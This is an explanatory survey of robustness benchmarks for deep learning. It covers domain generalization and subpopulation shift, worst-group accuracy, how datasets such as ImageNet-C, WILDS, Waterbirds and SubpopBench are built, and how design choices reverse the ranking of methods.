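# Distribution-shift and subgroup robustness benchmarks for deep learning: how they differ and how their design changes the ranking of methods

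## What a robustness benchmark measures

A robustness benchmark tests how well a trained machine-learning model performs on data unlike its training data, or on small subgroups of the data that carry little weight in an overall score. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to compare learning methods, the procedures that turn training data into a model. The models are mostly deep neural networks that classify photographs, medical scans or text. A benchmark consists of one or more datasets, rules for using them, and a formula that converts predictions into a score. Because these components differ between benchmarks, two robustness benchmarks can rank the same methods differently.

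### Training, validation and test data

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the usual recipe as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do anything they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. In practice, builders also set aside a third portion, the validation data, to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and a checkpoint (a saved state of the network from some point in training). Model selection is the rule by which they make these choices before the final test. Choosing on the test data would inflate the score.

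The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM picks the $f$ that minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the average training loss, which estimates the expected loss on the distribution that produced the training data. This is reasonable when the test data come from the same distribution (in-distribution, or ID), but the justification weakens when they come from a different one (out-of-distribution, or OOD). ERM is still the baseline for nearly every method intended to improve robustness.

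### How a high average can hide failure

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, open with three photographs of cows. A commercial image-tagging service ranked "cow" first for a cow on an alpine pasture, but did not include it in the top five labels for cows on a beach. A natural explanation is that most cows in training photographs stand on grass, so grass helps to predict "cow". Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning a link between the label and some other property of the example that helps prediction on the training distribution but does not hold elsewhere.

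Using grass to recognize cows lowers the average loss, so ERM does not discourage it. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because training and test sets draw on the same patterns of co-occurrence, as Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Stranger Things*. If 2% of cow photographs show a beach, a model that misclassifies all of them loses only two percentage points of accuracy on cows.

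Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself prove that a model relies on the background. The animals in those pictures may also be smaller, stand in another pose, or look more like a neighboring species. A low score shows that the model does badly under some condition, but to find out why, a researcher has to vary one factor at a time or inspect which parts of the image drive the prediction.

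Robustness benchmarks address the averaging problem by scoring a model separately under several conditions. A context is any condition that gets its own score, and the two main kinds are domains and groups. A domain is a source or setting of data, such as one hospital, one camera location or one drawing style. A group is a subset of examples that the designers define by attributes (recorded properties other than the label), labels or both. For example, two labels (cow and camel) and two values of the background attribute (grass and sand) give four groups, and cows on sand would typically be among the small ones.

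Beery and colleagues split their data by context, which gave them five portions instead of three. Their photographs came from 20 locations of camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They reserved nine locations for OOD testing and one for OOD validation. From the other ten, they used photographs taken on odd days for ID testing, a random 5% of those taken on even days for ID validation, and the rest for training. Anyone tuning a classifier on this dataset can therefore choose between two validation sets, and the model that does best on one may not do best on the other.

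### Domain generalization and subpopulation shift

Most robustness benchmarks pose one of two problems, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, express both with a single formula. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in context $g$. The source distribution, which supplies the training data, is a mixture of these with weights $\alpha_g$. The target distribution, on which the model will have to work, mixes the same components with weights $\beta_g$:

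$$P_{\text{source}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{target}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one. A weight of 0.9 means that the context supplies 90% of the examples.

In subpopulation shift, every context in the target also occurs in the source, but the proportions differ. In symbols, $\alpha_g>0$ wherever $\beta_g>0$, and $\beta\neq\alpha$. For example, the training data contain some cows on sand, but few. Benchmarks of this type usually report a method's performance on the context where it does worst.

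In domain generalization the training and test domains are disjoint, so $\alpha_g=0$ wherever $\beta_g>0$. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the task as learning from labeled data in domains $1,\dots,d$ to predict well on domain $d+1$, with no data from that domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, by contrast, the learner also gets unlabeled examples from the test domain. The usual score for domain generalization is an average over the test domains.

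The two problems overlap. A test domain may appear very rarely in the training data, and some datasets combine both problems, such as satellite images from new years but familiar regions.

The two problems differ in what a learner can achieve. Without some assumption that ties seen to unseen domains, no method can guarantee a low error on the unseen ones. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool built from the records of well-funded hospitals and then used on a rural population. If the hospital populations are all identical and the rural one is markedly different, there is little reason to expect the tool to work well there, however many hospitals took part.

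Dwork and colleagues replace the absolute goal with a relative one. They discard every candidate predictor that errs too often at any observed hospital, then require the learned model to do about as well on the new population as the worst remaining predictor. If the observed hospitals are uninformative about the new population, some remaining predictors will do poorly on it and the guarantee becomes empty, as it should. A domain generalization benchmark therefore tests both the method and whether the method's assumption about how domains resemble each other fits the benchmark's domains.

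### Why the worst group matters

The answer is firmer for subpopulation shift, because every component $P_g$ is present in training and only the target weights $\beta_g$ are unknown. If $R_g(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$, the expected loss on the target is the weighted average $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$.

Suppose nobody knows $\beta$ and the aim is to be safe whatever it turns out to be. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term. It equals that term when all the weight sits on the group with the largest loss. Hence

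$$\sup_{\beta}\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)=\max_g R_g(f),$$

and guarding against every possible $\beta$ comes down to choosing the $f$ that minimizes the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the same argument in the language of linear programming: the target loss is linear in $\beta$, the permitted values of $\beta$ form a simplex, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, where the mixture consists of a single group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, take this objective as their definition of the goal under subpopulation shift. For accuracy the signs reverse, and the lowest score over all mixtures is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

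The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that each $P_g$ stays fixed. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this assumption often fails for small groups, whose few training examples may represent the group poorly. If all the training cows on sand were photographed at noon, good performance on them is weak evidence of good performance at dusk.

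The derivation also allows any value of $\beta$, including one where every example is a cow on sand. If the proportions are known to stay near those of the training data, $\beta$ can be restricted to a neighborhood of $\alpha$. Jo and colleagues include this option in their general formula but set it aside for spurious correlations, where the convention is to assume no reliable knowledge of the future proportions. Whether that convention is prudent or too pessimistic depends on the application.

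Training loss can also differ from test loss. A large network can often fit every training example perfectly, which makes its average and worst-group training losses both zero. ERM and worst-group minimization then have the same optimum on the training data. Any difference between them on new data must come from how training proceeds and when it stops, so tuning is part of any comparison of the two methods.

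### Three older names for what changes

Statisticians also classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ changes:

- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, as when a camera starts to deliver night pictures of the same species.
- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms.
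- Concept shift: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news article that is local news for one paper and world news for another.

Subpopulation shift need not fit any of these. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patient records that contain both demographic features and symptoms. Covariate shift can be read as assuming that the features cause the label, which fails here because symptoms do not cause a disease. Label shift can be read as assuming that the label causes the features, which fails because a disease does not cause a patient's age.

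Cheng and colleagues assume instead that the distribution of symptoms stays fixed within each combination of demographic group and disease status, while the frequencies of the combinations may change. This is the same mixture formula, with groups defined by attribute and label together. The cows and camels example also fits it. If more cows appear on sand, the typical picture of a cow changes, so the label shift assumption fails. The covariate shift assumption fails too, because a photograph so blurred that only the sand is recognizable is now less likely to show a camel.

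### Two methods, opposite rankings

An invented example shows how this affects comparisons between methods. The majority group has 90% of the examples and the minority group has 10%. Method A scores 96% on the majority and 60% on the minority, while Method B scores 90% on the majority and 80% on the minority.

On test data with the same proportions, A averages $0.9\times96+0.1\times60=92.4$ and B averages $0.9\times90+0.1\times80=89.0$, so A scores 3.4 points higher. On a balanced test, where each group counts for half, A averages 78 and B averages 85. Yang and colleagues call this average "adjusted accuracy". On worst-group accuracy, B leads by 20 points, 80 to 60.

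| Majority share in the test, or metric | Method A | Method B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.4 | 89.0 | A |
| 80% | 88.8 | 88.0 | A |
| about 77% | 87.7 | 87.7 | tie |
| 70% | 85.2 | 87.0 | B |
| 50% (balanced) | 78.0 | 85.0 | B |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60.0 | 80.0 | B |

A leads by 6 points on the majority and B leads by 20 on the minority, so they tie when the majority share $p$ satisfies $6p=20(1-p)$, which gives $p=20/26$, or about 77%. This share depends only on the two leads, not on the absolute accuracies. Both models are the same in every row of the table. A rank reversal is a change in which of two methods scores higher, caused by a change in the evaluation.

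In the table, A scores higher whenever the majority share is at least 80%, so a hospital certain that the share will never fall below that should choose A. If the share might fall to 70%, B has the better worst-case accuracy. If the patients belong to a third group that neither method was trained on, the four accuracies are not enough to choose between the methods.

### The decisions behind a score

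The designers and users of a benchmark make at least seven decisions before any method is scored, and each can reverse the ranking of methods A and B.

- Which contexts to include. Add a third group on which A scores 70% and B scores 50%, and A takes the lead on worst-group accuracy, 60 to 50.
- How to define them. Suppose B's 80% on the minority consists of 95% on three quarters of it and 35% on the rest, while A scores 60% on both parts. Splitting the minority along that line puts A ahead on the worst group, though smaller groups also give noisier scores.
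- How strong to make the shift. The test proportions decide on which side of the 77% tie a comparison falls, and the training proportions affect how much a method learns about the minority in the first place.
- What the tuning rules allow. A and B could be two checkpoints from a single training run. Selection by average validation accuracy would then tend to pick A, and selection by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, would tend to pick B.
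- Which model to start from. Most methods begin with a network that someone has already trained on other data, and if those data contained plenty of cows on beaches, ERM may need less help.
- Which metric to report within a dataset: average, balanced or worst-group accuracy, or something else such as precision.
- How to aggregate across datasets. If B wins by 20 points on one dataset and A wins by one point on each of ten others, the mean accuracy favors B and a count of wins favors A.

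## How the main benchmarks are built

Benchmark designers use several methods to obtain test data that differs from the training data. Some alter existing test images or collect new ones to evaluate models that others have already trained. Some gather data from several domains and withhold one from training. Others change how often an attribute and a label occur together, or look for applications where changing conditions already cause errors. The official metric, which the designers report and expect others to report, usually reflects what they wanted to find out.

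| Benchmark | Data | Source of the shift | Contexts | Datasets | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Photographs | Repeat of the original collection | Whole test set | 1 | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs | Artificial noise, blur, weather and digital effects | Corruption type and severity | 1 | Mean corruption error |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs | Selection of images that a standard network gets wrong | Whole test set | 1 | Accuracy |
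| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Artistic medium | Whole test set | 1 | Error rate |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Artistic medium | Whole test set | 1 | Accuracy |
| ObjectNet | Photographs | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Whole test set | 1 | Accuracy |
| DomainBed | Images | Drawing style, camera location, digit rotation and others | Domains | 7 | Accuracy, averaged over held-out domains |
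| MMDG-Bench | Video, audio, text, machine signals | Kitchen, type of actor, operating condition, source dataset | Domains | 6 | Mainly accuracy, averaged over held-out domains |
| NICO++ (SubpopBench version) | Photographs | Setting, such as grass or water | Class and setting | 1 | Worst-group accuracy |
| WILDS | Images, text, molecules, code | Hospital, camera, user, region, year and others | Domains or groups | 10 | Differs by dataset |
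| Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI | Photographs, sentence pairs | Link between label and attribute | Label and attribute | 3 | Worst-group accuracy |
| Colored MNIST | Tinted handwritten digits | Link between label and color | Domains | 1 | Accuracy on the held-out domain |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Photographs | Link between animal and background | Label and background | 1 | Worst-group accuracy |
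| BREEDS | Photographs | Subclasses absent from training | Sets of subclasses | Several | Accuracy on unseen subclasses |
| SubpopBench | Photographs, text, chest X-rays | Group proportions, or missing groups | Groups | 12 | Worst-group accuracy, with others alongside |
| TableShift | Tables | School, region, insurance type and others | ID and OOD domains | 15 | Accuracy and its drop from ID to OOD |
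| WhyShift | Tables | Place, year or age mix | Source–target pairs | 5 | Accuracy on the target |

### New test sets for ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by the object they show, and most work uses a version with 1,000 classes. Because so many public models are trained on ImageNet, a benchmark designer can publish a test set alone, and anyone with a trained classifier can evaluate it on that set. Such a test set compares finished models but doesn't provide the separate training domains or group labels that some methods need.

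Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to test whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated ImageNet scores (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). To avoid a distribution shift, they searched Flickr for pictures from the same period as the originals, gave crowd workers the original labeling instructions, and sampled 10,000 of the images that passed. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the drop more to slightly harder images than to overfitting, because they could almost restore the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

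*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) notes that later researchers repurposed ImageNetV2 to measure robustness to natural shifts. It also cites an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how Recht's team selected the images shrinks the accuracy drop to 3.6 points.

ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), measures how well classifiers handle everyday image degradation, as opposed to distortions that an attacker designs for a particular model. It uses software to apply 15 corruptions, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, which gives 75 altered versions of every image.

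Some corruptions hide an object more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale the errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scores 76.7, so its error rates average about 77% of AlexNet's. A second version of the metric first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the corruptions degrade performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because they want to test models on unfamiliar ones.

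Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected the images in ImageNet-A for their difficulty. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they suspected that classifiers label many ordinary test images correctly by using simple cues such as the background, and they wanted to exclude those images. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 pictures for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked clear pictures by hand from those that remained. Of 81,413 downloaded dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 after the cap on confusions and 80 after the manual selection.

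ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, and its designers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A because the designers kept only images that it misclassified. The score of any other network depends partly on how many of ResNet-50's mistakes it shares.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other depictions. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such images for ImageNet-R, which they introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by searching mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers and then graduate students filtered the results, which left 30,000 images in 200 classes. The dataset tests whether classifiers that rely on natural textures can recognize abstract renditions, and whether methods that help on artificial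 corruptions also help on naturally occurring changes.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether models can extrapolate beyond photographs. It has 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Where a class had fewer than 50 usable sketches, the designers flipped and rotated some to reach 50. ImageNet-R includes many of these sketches, without the mirrored duplicates, so results on the two datasets are not independent evidence.

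ObjectNet's designers had new photographs taken to make a test set with less bias than existing ones. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), crowd workers used a mobile app to photograph objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories. ImageNet classifiers can be tested only on the 113 categories that also occur in ImageNet, which hold 18,574 images. The license forbids using ObjectNet to tune any model. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* adds boxes around the objects and uses the images to test detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them.

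In most of these collections, several factors change at once. To separate them, *The Many Faces of Robustness* also introduced StreetView StoreFronts, which has its own training set of 200,000 shop-front photographs taken in North America in 2019 with one camera system. Each of its four OOD test sets changes one factor. Two contain photographs from earlier years, one contains photographs from France, and one contains photographs from an older camera. DeepFashion Remixed applies the same design to clothing photographs, with 48,000 training images and eight OOD test sets that vary size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom.

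### Suites with held-out domains

Domain generalization methods need several training domains, which a bare test set cannot supply. By 2020 many papers had proposed such methods, but they used different datasets, networks and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under common conditions. Its first release brings together seven existing image datasets:

- PACS, whose domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
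- VLCS, in which each of four older photograph collections is a domain.
- Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, with locations as domains.
- DomainNet, whose domains are visual styles.
- Rotated MNIST, with handwritten digits from the MNIST collection at six angles from 0° to 75°.
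- Colored MNIST, with digits whose color carries information about the label.

The software trains a model on all domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. The score for a dataset is the average accuracy across these tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also changed Rotated MNIST. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so the test digits also appear in the training data. They divided the full digit collection among the angles, so results on their version are not directly comparable with older ones.

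*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that combine several kinds of input. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers six datasets. EPIC-Kitchens shows eight kinds of action in three kitchens, and HAC shows seven kinds of action performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures. Both supply video, audio and optical flow (how pixels move between frames). HUST Motor contains vibration and sound recordings of machines under four operating conditions, for fault diagnosis. The last three, CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI and CH-SIMS, contain video, audio and text for judging a speaker's sentiment, and each serves as one domain.

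Combinations of datasets, input types and domains give 95 tasks. Models train on several domains in some tasks and on only one in others. Accuracy is the main metric, and the sentiment tasks also use mean absolute error and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Dong and colleagues also test models with corrupted or missing inputs. They take their model selection rule from DomainBed, an older suite built to study the same question in image classifiers.

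NICO++ also started as a domain generalization benchmark, but SubpopBench uses a redesigned version. Yang and colleagues took 60 object classes in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. They reserved 25 images from each combination of class and setting for validation and 50 for testing, and removed combinations with fewer than 75 images from training. The smallest training group therefore has no images, and a method has to handle combinations it never saw in training, such as an animal and a setting that each appeared there but never together.

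### WILDS

Koh and colleagues designed WILDS because many earlier benchmarks relied on artificial shifts or combinations of unrelated datasets, and robustness to these shifts may not carry over to real applications. They worked with specialists in each field to adapt ten existing datasets. In each dataset, the shift had to matter in practice and substantially reduce performance, and the training data had to contain several domains from which a method could learn.

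| WILDS dataset | Prediction | Contexts | Number of contexts | Examples | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | Cameras | 323 | 203,029 | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or not | Hospitals | 5 | 455,954 | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | 51 | 125,510 | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 biochemical tests | Molecular scaffolds | 120,084 | 437,929 | Average precision, averaged over tests |
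| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads | Imaging sessions | 47 | 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Demographic identity and label | 16 | 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use | Years and regions | 16 × 5 | 523,846 | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Asset wealth | Countries, urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
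| Amazon | Star rating | Reviewers | 2,586 | 539,502 | 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers |
| Py150 | Next piece of program code | Code repositories | 8,421 | 150,000 | Accuracy on class and method names |

The number of Amazon reviewers is uncertain, because Koh and colleagues list 2,586 in their overview but describe a training set with 5,008.

The metrics reflect the applications. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each species with equal weight, because ecologists care most about rare animals. The public competition that supplied the iWildCam pictures had used average accuracy, which depends mostly on common species. For Amazon, the 10th percentile measures performance for reviewers on whom the model does badly, without letting the single worst reviewer determine the score.

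WILDS includes only datasets where the shift substantially lowers performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often real shifts hurt performance. Koh and colleagues examined and excluded several datasets where the shift made little difference, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations.

Camelyon17 shows how much a dataset can change on its way into a benchmark. The original came from a challenge on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Koh and colleagues converted it as follows:

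1. They took 50 digitized tissue slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists had outlined the tumors.
2. They reduced the resolution fourfold in each direction and cut the slides into squares of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time.
3. They labeled a square as tumor if its central 32 by 32 pixels contained any tumor tissue. They labeled it as normal if the center contained no tumor and at least 20% normal tissue, and discarded squares that met neither condition.
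4. They balanced the classes, so that tumors make up half of every portion of the data.
5. They assigned three hospitals to training, a fourth to OOD validation and a fifth to OOD testing. For the test they chose the hospital whose images looked most distinctive.

The three training hospitals supply 302,436 squares for training and 33,560 for ID validation. The fourth hospital supplies 34,904 and the fifth 85,054. Because the classes are balanced, plain accuracy is easy to interpret, but it is measured on a mix of tissue that no laboratory would see.

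The ID validation squares come from the same 30 slides as the training squares. Since the window moves 32 pixels at a time, neighboring squares share two thirds of their area, so a high ID score may partly reflect overlap with the training squares. There is no ID test set. OOD results also vary widely between training runs that differ only in random seed, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on the other datasets.

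### Constructed subgroup tests

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test whether a method could stop a network from relying on a spurious correlation known in advance. Making their own dataset let them control that correlation. The bird photographs come from CUB, an existing dataset for classifying 200 species that includes an exact outline of every bird.

They labeled seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background from Places, a collection of scenes. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. *ExMap* (2024) gives the resulting counts:

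| Training group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% |

Unlike in the training set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on each background in the 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable score. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a typical application would not have such a balanced validation set, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions.

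Sagawa and colleagues also converted two existing datasets to the same format as Waterbirds. One of them, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities labeled with many facial attributes. They use hair color, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the attribute. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Because the correlation was already in the data, they could not produce more examples of the rare group, which they could do for Waterbirds.

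MultiNLI was built to test language understanding. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often used negation words when writing contradictions, so a model can guess "contradiction" when it finds such a word. To turn the dataset into a subgroup benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues mark whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining this mark with the three labels gives six groups.

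The official MultiNLI test answers are not public, and the online leaderboard does not report scores by group. The robustness benchmark therefore uses a new split of the pooled public data, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The smallest training group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

Colored MNIST is more artificial than any of these. It consists of handwritten digits tinted so that color helps predict the label, and the strength and direction of this link vary between domains. $P(Y\mid X)$ therefore varies too, whereas in DomainBed's other datasets the domain probably affects only how the images look.

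MetaShift and BREEDS create shifts by regrouping existing photographs. MetaShift is a general procedure for making datasets from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated everyday scenes. In its best-known dataset, which has only 2,276 training images, cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. BREEDS uses WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to group ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A model trains on some subclasses of each broad class and is tested on others. Living17, for example, has 17 broad classes of living things. BREEDS calls this subpopulation shift, but it is closer to domain generalization as Koh and colleagues define it, because the test subclasses are absent from training.

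Waterbirds remains in use. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports results on it for a new method. Cheng and colleagues use it for transfer learning, with the skewed training images as the source dataset and the combined validation and test images (6,993 examples) as the target.

### SubpopBench

Most studies of subgroup methods had covered a few datasets with similar shifts. Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to test whether methods that help with one type of shift also help with others. It combines the existing tests with four medical datasets.

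| SubpopBench dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Background | 4,795 | 56 |
| CelebA | Hair color | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Background | 2,276 | 196 |
| ImageNetBG | 9 object classes | Background, not recorded | 183,006 | Not defined |
| NICO++ | 60 object classes | Setting | 62,657 | 0 |
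| Living17 | 17 classes of living things | Subclass, not recorded | 39,780 | Not defined |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation | 206,175 | 1,521 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Demographic identity | 148,304 | 1,003 |
| MIMICNotes | Death of a patient | Gender | 16,149 | 676 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any finding on a chest X-ray | Race and gender | 303,591 | 7,846 |
| CheXpert | Any finding on a chest X-ray | Race and gender | 167,093 | 506 |
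| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia | Hospital | 338,134 | 574 |

In ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on objects in front of mismatched backgrounds. CXRMultisite mixes X-rays from Boston and Stanford so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones come from Stanford. A network can then do well in training by recognizing the hospital. The other three medical datasets contain no deliberately introduced correlation.

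Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy along with average accuracy, precision, F1 and several other measures. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the worst class.

Datasets with the same name can differ between benchmarks. The three splits of CivilComments in SubpopBench total 244,436 comments, compared with 448,000 in WILDS, although Yang and colleagues say they use the WILDS splits.

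### Tabular suites

Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep much of their data in tables, which the image and text benchmarks do not cover. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 binary classification tasks from finance, education, medicine and public policy. Each task uses a chosen variable to separate training domains from test domains. One task is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and the test students attend different schools from the training students. Another is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to the hospital within 30 days, and the test patients were admitted through a different route from the training patients.

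Gardner and colleagues report accuracy and the shift gap, which is OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy. As in WILDS, they included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lose accuracy under the shift. The drop ranges from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in another region to 34.49 points for the student task. Domain generalization methods cannot run on five of the 15 tasks because those five have only one training domain.

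*TabFSBench* (2025) adds a tabular benchmark for feature shifts, in which the set of available columns changes between training and use.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on one population on a second population, and compared its performance with the best a model could achieve on the second. The two were close for the demographic comparisons used in earlier tabular studies, which suggests that the relation between features and label hardly changed. For the WhyShift benchmark, they therefore looked for cases where this relation does change.

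WhyShift has seven source-target pairs drawn from three US Census datasets and two traffic datasets. In one pair, the model is trained to predict income in California and tested in Puerto Rico. Another moves from taxi trips in New York to trips in Bogotá. For each pair, Liu and colleagues estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from a change in the features and how much from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Changes in the features alone were rare, so they made one such pair from Californian income data, in which people aged 25 or under make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target.

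## Which kinds of shift a benchmark includes

Most robustness methods correct one fault in the training data, such as a rare class or a misleading background, and they tend to rank higher in suites where more datasets have that fault. To see which methods a suite favors, one must first identify the faults in each dataset. Yang and colleagues do this for subpopulation shift by splitting the probability that a classifier estimates into three factors.

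### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, whose relation to the label is stable, and attributes $a$, whose relation to the label may vary. In a bird photograph, the bill and plumage would be core features and the background an attribute. Bayes' theorem gives $P(y\mid x)=P(x\mid y)P(y)/P(x)$. Writing $x$ as the pair $(x_{\text{core}},a)$ and applying the chain rule above and below the line gives

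$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

They assume the core term is the same in training and test, so any harmful change must come from the attribute term or the class term.

The attribute term can have a large effect, as the Waterbirds training counts show. If the bird in a photograph is too blurred to identify, the core term is 1. The class term is 0.232, because 23.2% of the training images show waterbirds. About 95% of waterbirds appear on water, but only 25.9% of all birds do, so the attribute term for a water background is $0.950/0.259\approx3.67$. Multiplying the class and attribute terms gives an 85% chance that the bird is a waterbird. On a land background, the attribute term is 0.068 and the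 chance is 1.6%. In the test images, half of each bird type appears on each background, so the attribute term is 1 and the background gives no information about the bird type.

The four basic types of shift correspond to different faults in these terms:

- Spurious correlation: in training, an attribute value is much more common with one label than it is overall, so $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$. In the test data the two are equal.
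- Attribute imbalance: in training, one attribute value is much more common than another within a class, so $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a'\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$. In the test data they are equally common.
- Class imbalance: in training, $p(y)\gg p(y')$ for some pair of labels. In the test data they are equally common.
- Attribute generalization: some attribute values have probability zero in training but occur in the test data.

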